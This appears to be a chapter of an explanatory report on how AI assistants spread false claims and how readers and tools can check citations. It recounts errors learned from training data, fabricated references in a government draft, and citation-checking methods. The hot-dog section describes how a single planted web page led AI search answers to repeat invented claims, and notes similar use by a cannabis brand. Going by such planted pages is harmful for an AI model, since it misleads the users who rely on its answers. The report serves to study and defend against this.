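The Indian broadcaster NDTV reports that chatbots began to change their answers after Osmanovic Thunström made the experiment public. The companies may have intervened, but retrieval alone could explain the change. The few pages about bixonimania had presented it as real before the disclosure, but afterwards a search would also find news reports and a Wikipedia article that called it fake. The preprint server's *Withdrawn* notice now gives "fabricated and non-authentic content" as the reason for removing the second preprint.

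### Vegetative electron microscopy

The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" sounds like a laboratory technique but means nothing, and it arose by accident. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, traced it to two unrelated mistakes. First, the digitisation of two papers from the 1950s joined "vegetative" in one column of text to "electron" in the next. The second mistake was probably a mistranslation of "scanning electron microscopy", a real technique, since the Farsi words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by a single dot. Iranian papers from 2017 and 2019 used the wrong phrase in English.

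Retraction Watch (2025) reports that a Russian chemist spotted the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" in a published paper and posted about it online in November 2022. Springer Nature retracted that paper in 2024, citing several problems, including compromised peer review. Elsevier at first defended the phrase in a different paper as a short way of saying "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", although the structures in that paper were cellulose made by bacteria. It later issued a correction. By April 2025, Google Scholar listed 22 papers with the phrase.

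To find out whether models had learned the nonsense phrase, Snoswell and colleagues gave them passages from the original papers to complete. GPT-3 consistently produced the phrase, while the older models GPT-2 and BERT did not. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 also produced it. The 17 most likely completions from one version of GPT-3.5 were all the phrase.

This is much stronger evidence than the bixonimania answers that a model learned an error in training. GPT-3 had no web search, so the phrase must have come from its weights. The researchers compared what is known about different models' training data and concluded that Common Crawl was the most likely source.

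It is less clear when the phrase entered the training data. In Freethink's *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real*, Witzenberger argues that the difference between GPT-3 and older models shows when it arrived. But GPT-3 has more than 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2, and larger models memorise more, so GPT-2 may have been trained on the phrase without learning it well enough to reproduce it.

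The test also doesn't show how often a model would use the phrase in an ordinary answer. A model that completes a badly digitised passage with the original error may just be reciting the passage, as Llama did with an article by the Russian broadcaster RT.

It is also uncertain whether AI spread the phrase through the scientific literature. The papers from 2017 and 2019 came out before GPT-3, which was released in 2020. Retraction Watch reports that most of the papers found in an early search had authors from Iran. That pattern fits a translation error or copying within a paper mill better than a mistake by models used worldwide. Still, the phrase became more common in the 2020s, so AI writing tools may have added to the problem.

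If developers removed every document that contains the phrase before training the next model, they would also remove the articles that identify it as an error, as Snoswell and colleagues point out.

### One web page about hot dogs

In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain published a page on his website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. He put himself first, citing a South Dakota contest that never took place. He says in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that Google and ChatGPT presented his claims as fact within 24 hours. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* reports that Gemini repeated the page's text almost word for word and that Claude did not repeat the claim.

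The assistants must have retrieved the page, because one day is far too short for the false claim to have entered through training. The title of Schneier's blog post about the test, *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026), wrongly suggests that it did.

Germain picked a subject that hardly anyone had written about, an extreme case of a data void. His success is therefore weak evidence about how AI tools handle questions that many reliable pages answer. He expects the tools to do well on common knowledge, such as Plato's main ideas.

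Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider then tried to take the title from Germain with a page about a later contest, but the AI answer still named him as champion. He thinks this was mainly because other pages now mentioned him, including his own BBC article about the test. If he is right, an article that exposed the false claim also helped keep it in the answers. Notopoulos's attempt became known because she was responding to a famous success, and other failed attempts may never be reported.

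When Gizmodo later repeated the question, Google's AI Overview answered that no prominent technology journalists were known for competitive hot dog eating. ChatGPT first made up a list of hypothetical champions, then, after further questions, described Germain's claim as fake. But Germain had also published a page about traffic police who were supposedly good at hula-hooping. When his interviewer at Scientific American looked this up during their conversation, Google's AI Overview presented the invented officers as real.

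Companies use similar methods to sell products. Gizmodo describes one of Germain's examples, in which AI answers repeated a cannabis brand's false claim that its products were "free from side effects". Such a page resembles the Harrow Falls pipe company's more than the hot dog joke, because its publisher profits if people believe it.

Google's spam policy now explicitly covers attempts to manipulate AI answers in its search engine, and sites that break the rules may rank lower or disappear from the results. PPC Land (2026) dates this wording to 15 May 2026 and notes that it clarifies existing rules without adding new ones. eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown* connects the change with the BBC's investigation. Google can only enforce the policy once it detects a violation, and a single page on a personal website may be hard to spot.

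### South Africa's draft AI policy

On 10 April 2026 the South African government published a Cabinet-approved draft national policy on AI for public comment. After the media questioned some of its academic references, the communications department investigated and confirmed that the draft contained fictitious sources, according to African News Agency (2026). The minister responsible, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft on 26 April. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reports that at least 10% of the academic references were fictitious.

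Reuters reports that Malatsi said the "most plausible explanation" was that someone had included AI-generated citations without properly checking them. Moonstone's *Draft AI policy scrapped after fake citation findings* notes that he presented this as likely, not established. DLA Piper writes that the fictitious references suggested that AI tools had generated the draft itself. The references alone don't show this, because officials could have written the text and used an assistant only to find sources.

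If Malatsi is right, the error began as a hallucination and spread when people copied it. Looking up each reference before publication would have caught it.

Like the audits of published papers, the withdrawn draft does not identify the model that produced the references. To find out which models invent references, researchers have to test them directly, as *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) does.

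Similar cases have occurred outside South Africa. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) reports that fabricated citations in the US government's "Make America Healthy Again" report were discovered only after publication, and that Deloitte Australia had to refund A$98,000 for a government report that contained such citations.

Fasken (2026), another law firm, expects the general direction of South Africa's policy to stay much the same, because the draft built on a government framework from August 2024 that remains in place.

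## Methods for checking citations and claims

Looking up references catches fictitious ones, like those in South Africa's draft AI policy, but not misdescriptions of real sources. A full check of a cited claim establishes whether the work exists, whether it supports the claim, whether the claim is true, and whether the sources that agree on it are independent of each other. Programs can do much of the early work, but the later steps need more judgement, and the reader must supply much of it.

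### Does the work exist?

A reference checker splits a reference list into entries, and each entry into a title, authors, venue, year and identifier. It then searches databases such as Crossref and OpenAlex for a matching record. If it finds no match, the work may not exist, but the checker may also have misread the entry, or the databases may lack the work.

*CiteAudit* describes a checker that runs the least resource-intensive searches first. It looks for the reference among those it has already verified, then compares it with the top web search results, and consults Google Scholar and publishers' records only if those steps don't settle whether the reference is genuine. On references from real papers, it caught 444 of 467 fakes, which included real works cited with wrong details, and wrongly flagged 149 of 2,889 genuine references. GPTZero, a commercial tool, caught 338 of the fakes and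 wrongly flagged 1,358 of the genuine references, almost half.

Untidy references seem to cause many of the false alarms. GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged none of 3,586 genuine references taken from clean database records. It wrongly flagged 1,379 of the 2,889 references taken from real papers, where references often have missing details or odd formatting.

As with filters for planted documents, a larger share of a citation checker's alarms are false when fakes are rarer. About 14% of the references in the real-world test of the *CiteAudit* checker were fake. Zhao and colleagues estimated that, in August 2025, 0.27% of references in PubMed Central did not exist. If the checker had the same error rates there, only about 1 in 21 of its alarms would be correct.

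*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) tested five free tools on 104 references from three documents. A manual check of every reference had found problems in 33, such as invented works, wrong authors and broken identifiers.

| Tool | Problem references caught (of 33) | Sound references wrongly flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
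| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

The sample is too small to rank the tools, but all five wrongly flagged more than a quarter of the sound references. Badalova and Mayr attribute the errors to faulty text extraction from PDFs, sensitivity to the format of bibliography files, and gaps in the databases. They recommend checking every flagged reference by hand.

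Such errors can also distort research on the problem. In *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, İlter (2026) withdrew his January estimate that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers led nowhere. His program had read the references from PDFs, where a missing space could join an identifier to the next word, and had mistaken pieces of tables for references. When he used the source files for the PDFs instead, he found 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14%. None of the 939 citations the first program had flagged was fabricated. Zhao and colleagues' estimate is less exposed to this problem because they subtracted a baseline failure rate.

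Nine of the 13 fabrications combined parts of real works. One used the name of a real system, ContrastiveMix, with the wrong authors and an altered title. Two carried the correct identifier of the paper they distorted, so looking it up would have seemed to confirm them. An automatic comparison of author names flagged only two of the nine, and İlter had to read the entries to find the rest. He prepared his verdicts with an AI assistant's help, and nobody checked them independently.

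A reference that fits the subject closely may still be fake. The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* reports that 18 of the 30 references in one urology paper from the *Lancet* audit were fabricated, and that all of them matched the paper's narrow surgical topic.

Checking only papers with many flagged references can reduce false accusations. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) found that every conference paper with nine or more flagged references contained hallucinated ones, but when a paper had only a few flags, they often came from reading errors. However, most affected papers had only a few hallucinated references, so this rule would miss them. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing education papers, instead treats an unmatched reference as one to inspect more closely.

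*Source or It Didn't Happen* (Li, Lin and Ma, 2026) describes a similarly cautious checker, CiteTracer, which has a separate verdict for cases that the evidence does not settle. It flagged 929 of 957 references that conference organisers had identified as fabricated and marked the other 28 as unsettled. This set contained no genuine references, so the test could not measure false alarms. In a separate test with artificial errors, CiteTracer wrongly flagged 3.3% of genuine references from clean files and 6.8% of those it read from PDFs.

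### Does the work support the claim?

*How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes SourceCheckup, a tool that checks whether the sources cited in medical answers support the claims. GPT-4 splits an answer into statements, and a program downloads every source the answer lists. GPT-4 then compares each statement with each source, so an answer with six statements and two sources needs 12 comparisons. A statement counts as supported if at least one source supports it.

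Three doctors judged 284 of these pairs. GPT-4 agreed with their majority verdict 88% of the time, while two doctors agreed with each other 85% of the time on average. In another sample, doctors confirmed the tool's verdict on 105 of 110 statements it had marked as unsupported.

The published version, Wu, Wu and colleagues' *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (2025), covers seven models and about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Between 50% and 90% of the models' answers contained at least one statement that the cited sources did not fully support. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements lacked support.

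SourceCheckup ignores where in the answer a citation stands, so it misses a citation attached to the wrong sentence. Two other measures take this into account. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, define them for ScholarQA-CS2, a test of research assistants:

$$\text{citation precision} = \frac{\text{citations that at least partly support their claim}}{\text{all citations}},$$

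$$\text{citation recall} = \frac{\text{claims that their citations fully support}}{\text{all claims}}.$$

Suppose that an answer about Harrow Falls makes five claims.

| Claim | Citation | Does it support the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Lead in children's blood fell by 11% | The 2018 correction | Yes |
| | The pipe company's page | No |
| It fell by nearly as much in towns with old pipes | The 2019 study | Yes |
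| The new pipes will last a century | The pipe company's page | Yes |
| The new pipes cost $9 million | None | – |
| Most residents are happy with them | None | – |

Three of the four citations support their claims, so precision is 75%. Three of the five claims have full support, so recall is 60%. ScholarQA-CS2 instead calculates precision for each claim and averages the results, which gives $(\tfrac12 + 1 + 1)/3$, or 83%, for the three claims with citations. The claim about a century of use counts in full towards both precision and recall, although its only source is the company that sells the pipes.

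These measures depend on the model that judges whether a source supports a claim. For *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) altered about 60% of the claims in a long report, then tested eight judge models on it, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5-mini. The judges rejected at least 86% of even the subtlest kinds of altered claim, and nearly all of those that stated the opposite of the truth. But they also rejected between 18% and 47% of the claims that the cited page did support. Two of the eight had helped to produce the reference labels, which a person then reviewed.

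A strict judge makes an assistant look worse than it is. If a share $\pi$ of claims has support, and the judge rejects a share $r$ of those and accepts a share $a$ of the others, the measured support is

$$\pi(1-r) + (1-\pi)\,a.$$

With $\pi = 0.8$, $r = 0.3$ and $a = 0.05$, the measured support rate is 57%, although the true rate is 80%. An overly strict judge may therefore explain some of the low support rates that Onweller and colleagues reported. But if the judge was equally strict throughout, its strictness would not explain why support fell so steeply when the assistants made more searches.

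Automated judges do worse when they have to say what is wrong with a citation. In *GANDR* (2026), which checks legal answers, the tool chose among four verdicts and matched two law-trained annotators 45.8% of the time. The tool and the annotators often agreed that a claim lacked support but chose different labels. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), a test of Chinese legal research reports, found much closer agreement between a model and an expert, with a kappa of 0.82 (0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement). *GANDR*'s comparison was harder in one respect, because its sample contained equal numbers of each verdict, including the rare ones.

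*LegalCiteTrust* also checks whether a cited law or case applies to the question. *When fluency outpaces provenance* similarly points out that a health source can exist and support the claim but be out of date or concern a different group of patients.

### Is the claim true?

To test whether a claim is true, a checker must look beyond the cited page. The usual method is to split an answer into single claims, rewrite each so that it makes sense on its own, search for evidence and judge each claim separately. A sentence such as "It fell by 11% after that" is useless as a search query until the checker fills in what fell, where and when.

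In 2023 Sewon Min and colleagues introduced FActScore, the share of an answer's individual claims that a chosen reference source supports. Using Wikipedia as the reference, they found support for 58% of the claims in biographies written by ChatGPT. A claim that Wikipedia doesn't mention lowers the score even if it is true.

SAFE, which Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2024, checks claims with repeated Google searches instead of Wikipedia. It agreed with human raters on 72% of about 16,000 claims. The researchers then examined 100 of the disagreements themselves and sided with SAFE in 76 of them. Human raters also make mistakes, so agreement with them is an imperfect measure of a checker's accuracy, especially when they have little time for each claim.

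Later systems use the same method to correct answers as well as score them. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* applies it to medical answers, where a single wrong dose can matter more than the overall score. Alber and colleagues' medical knowledge-graph screen is a narrower alternative.

Checking an article can cost much more than writing it. In *VEX-Bench*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had seven models write misleading news articles and gave them to a fact-checking agent that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 with web search. They estimated that checking an article cost about 18 US cents, about 12 times the 1.5 cents it cost to write. The ratio ranged from 3.6 for articles by Gemini 3.1 Pro to 169 for those by Grok 4.1 Fast, mainly because the models' prices differ. Web searches accounted for about two thirds of the cost of checking.

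The agent could not settle every claim. Some articles attributed invented findings to real government agencies, and refuting these would have required an expert or non-public data. A checker therefore needs a verdict for insufficient evidence, as CiteTracer has for references, so that it does not have to guess whether such claims are true or false.

An article can mislead even when most of its claims pass individual checks. *VEX-Bench* included distorted versions of real news stories. The agent found support for about 96% of the claims in the real stories and for 25% to 83% of those in the distorted versions, depending on the method of rewriting. Splitting a sentence into separate claims can even remove the error. "Lead fell by 11% because the town replaced its pipes" might become "the town replaced its pipes" and "lead fell by 11%", which are both true, and the check would miss the doubtful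 causal link.

### Are the sources and the checker independent?

To avoid counting copies as confirmation, a checker traces each source to whoever made the measurement or witnessed the event, and counts those origins instead of the pages. Shared wording, figures or mistakes suggest a common origin even when a page names no source. The 70 websites that give 40% for Harrow Falls all trace back to the pipe company, so they count as one source. Programs can help trace origins, but they miss most stories that journalists have reworked.

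The checker should be independent too. Suppose that an assistant gets 10% of its claims wrong and a checker misses 20% of the errors. If the checker's mistakes have nothing to do with the assistant's, 2% of all claims are undetected errors. But if half of the assistant's errors come from a false page that the checker also finds and always believes, the figure is

$$0.05 + 0.05 \times 0.2 = 0.06,$$

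or three times as high. Something like this may have happened in the tests by Zhu and colleagues, where the checking agent searched the same collection as the first agent.

Using the same model to write and check an answer can have a similar effect, since a model that learned the 40% figure in training may find it plausible both times. This seems to matter less when the model judges whether a source supports a claim and has the source's text to check against. In Wu and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 agreed with the doctors about as often when judging its own answers (88%) as when judging Claude's (89%).

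Checking an answer with a model from another company helps only if that model makes different mistakes. In the study by Leung and colleagues, GPT-OSS-120B from OpenAI and Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google agreed with each other far more closely (a kappa of 0.86) than either did with the human-reviewed labels (0.46 to 0.62). This suggests they shared many of their errors. A second model's approval therefore adds less than it seems, and a different search engine or a specialist database may add more.

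### Matching an answer to training text

An assistant may draw part of an answer from its training, which leaves the reader no page to open. OLMoTrace, which Jiacheng Liu and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, searches the training data of the institute's OLMo models for passages that match an answer word for word. It selects the longest and most unusual matches and shows the documents that contain them, usually within seconds. For the largest OLMo model at the time, it searched about 4.6 trillion tokens.

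A match shows that the model could have seen the wording, not that the document caused the answer. The model may have learned the claim from paraphrases, which an exact search doesn't find, or from many copies at once. To say that document $d$ caused answer $y$, one would have to know how much

$$p_{\text{with } d}(y) - p_{\text{without } d}(y)$$

differs from zero, where the two probabilities come from models trained with and without the document. If 70 pages state the 40% figure, this difference may be close to zero for each of them, although the 70 together explain the answer. OLMoTrace's developers themselves warn against reading the matches as causes or as supporting evidence.

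The tool can still help trace where a strange phrase such as "vegetative electron microscopy" might have come from. It works only with models whose developers publish the training data, which excludes ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

### What readers do with citations

Citations protect a reader only if someone opens them. The Pew Research Center studied the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When a Google results page had an AI summary, people clicked a link inside the summary on only 1% of visits. Many of these searches were probably trivial, so people may check more often when a lot depends on the answer. There is little evidence on how often users of research assistants check citations.

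People may trust an answer more because it has citations, whether or not they open them. In Search Arena, a 2025 study by Mihran Miroyan and colleagues, users compared pairs of answers from models with web search and voted for the better one. They tended to prefer answers with more citations, even when the cited pages did not directly support the claims. Votes don't directly measure trust, and answers with many citations may be better in other ways.

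In an experiment reported in 2025, Yifan Ding and colleagues found that people trusted a chatbot's answers more when the answers included citations, even random ones. People who checked the citations trusted the answers less, but this may be partly because suspicious people are more likely to check. Also in 2025, Haiwen Li and Sinan Aral reported a large experiment on AI search in which links raised trust even when they were wrong or invented.

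In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, doctors in the United States and the Netherlands described shortcuts for checking AI answers, including gut feeling, rereading the answer and asking the model further questions. Some looked at the references, which gave them a sense of security. The study relied on interviews, which can't show how often these habits catch an error. A doctor can spot an implausible answer by rereading it, but can't tell that way whether a plausible source is missing or misquoted.

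Part of the problem is that checking takes effort. *When fluency outpaces provenance* points out that readers have to do the checking after they receive a convenient answer, and that they often lack the time, expertise or database access to do it.

AI fact-checks could save this effort, but their results are mixed. In an experiment that Matthew DeVerna and colleagues published in 2024, ChatGPT correctly labelled about 90% of false political headlines, but seeing its verdicts did not make people better on average at telling true headlines from false ones, whereas fact-checks written by people did. People believed true headlines less when ChatGPT wrongly labelled them as false, and believed false headlines more when its verdict was uncertain.

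In another experiment that year, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had people talk with GPT-4 Turbo about a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker rated nearly all of a sample of the model's claims as true. The model may have done better because it gave detailed evidence in a conversation instead of a one-line verdict. Both experiments used models that are now old, and a more accurate fact-checker would mislead people less often.

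Mike Caulfield, who teaches people how to judge online information, advises users to treat an assistant's first answer as a starting point and ask it to look at the evidence again. This can make the assistant search again and compare the evidence for and against a claim. There seems to be no controlled test of this advice. The nearest evidence is from *DRNoise*, where telling GPT-5.4 to check its answer and keep searching improved its results, but it still failed to solve most of the tasks.

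The wording of a request to check an answer probably matters. When Philippe Laban and colleagues challenged models' answers in 2023 with questions such as "Are you sure?", the models changed their answers 46% of the time, and their accuracy fell by 17% on average. Unlike such questions, a request to look at the evidence again does not hint that the answer was wrong. But if the assistant rechecks in the same conversation, it starts from the same text, including any false page it has already read.

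### Checking one consequential claim

Suppose a town council near Harrow Falls is deciding whether to replace its lead pipes. An assistant answers that new pipes cut lead in children's blood by 18% in Harrow Falls, and cites the health department's 2017 report. A councillor could check the claim as follows.

1. **Write out the exact claim.** It should name the place, the people, the period, the amount and any claim about cause. Here it has two parts, that lead fell by 18% and that the new pipes were the reason. They need different evidence, and a source may support only one of them.

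2. **Find the report without using the assistant's link.** The councillor searches for the title on the health department's own website and compares the authors and date. A working identifier can belong to a distorted reference, and Google Scholar sometimes lists works that don't exist. If the report can't be found, the reason may be a gap in the search, so a call to the department is better than an accusation.

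3. **Read the passage and the text around it.** The report gives the 18% but makes no claim about what caused the fall. An automatic judge of support might have missed this difference or, being too strict, rejected the figure as well.

4. **Look for corrections, retractions and later versions.** This takes a few minutes and turns up the 2018 correction to 11%. Neither a lookup of the 2017 report nor a comparison with its text would have revealed the mistake.

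5. **Search for evidence against the claim, in neutral words.** "Lead in children's blood in towns near Harrow Falls" is a better query than "how new pipes cut lead", which assumes the answer. It leads to the 2019 study, in which lead fell by nearly as much in towns that kept their old pipes. Checking the assistant's sentences one by one would not have uncovered a study that it left out.

6. **Trace every supporting source to its origin.** Three newspapers also report a fall of 18%, but all of them quote the 2017 report. They add nothing to it, and they share its error. The 2019 study counts separately only if the university team made its own measurements.

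7. **Ask a different assistant in a new conversation.** The councillor leaves out the first answer and asks for the evidence on both sides, preferably from an assistant that uses another search engine. If it finds a new source, that source goes through the same steps. If it merely agrees, that is weak evidence, because the two assistants may have read the same pages or learned the same error.

8. **Rewrite the claim to fit the evidence, and ask an expert about what is left.** The councillor can now tell the council that lead fell by 11% in Harrow Falls and by nearly as much in neighbouring towns with old pipes. The amount of lead in the council's own tap water is a separate question, which no search will answer if nobody has measured it. A water test would.
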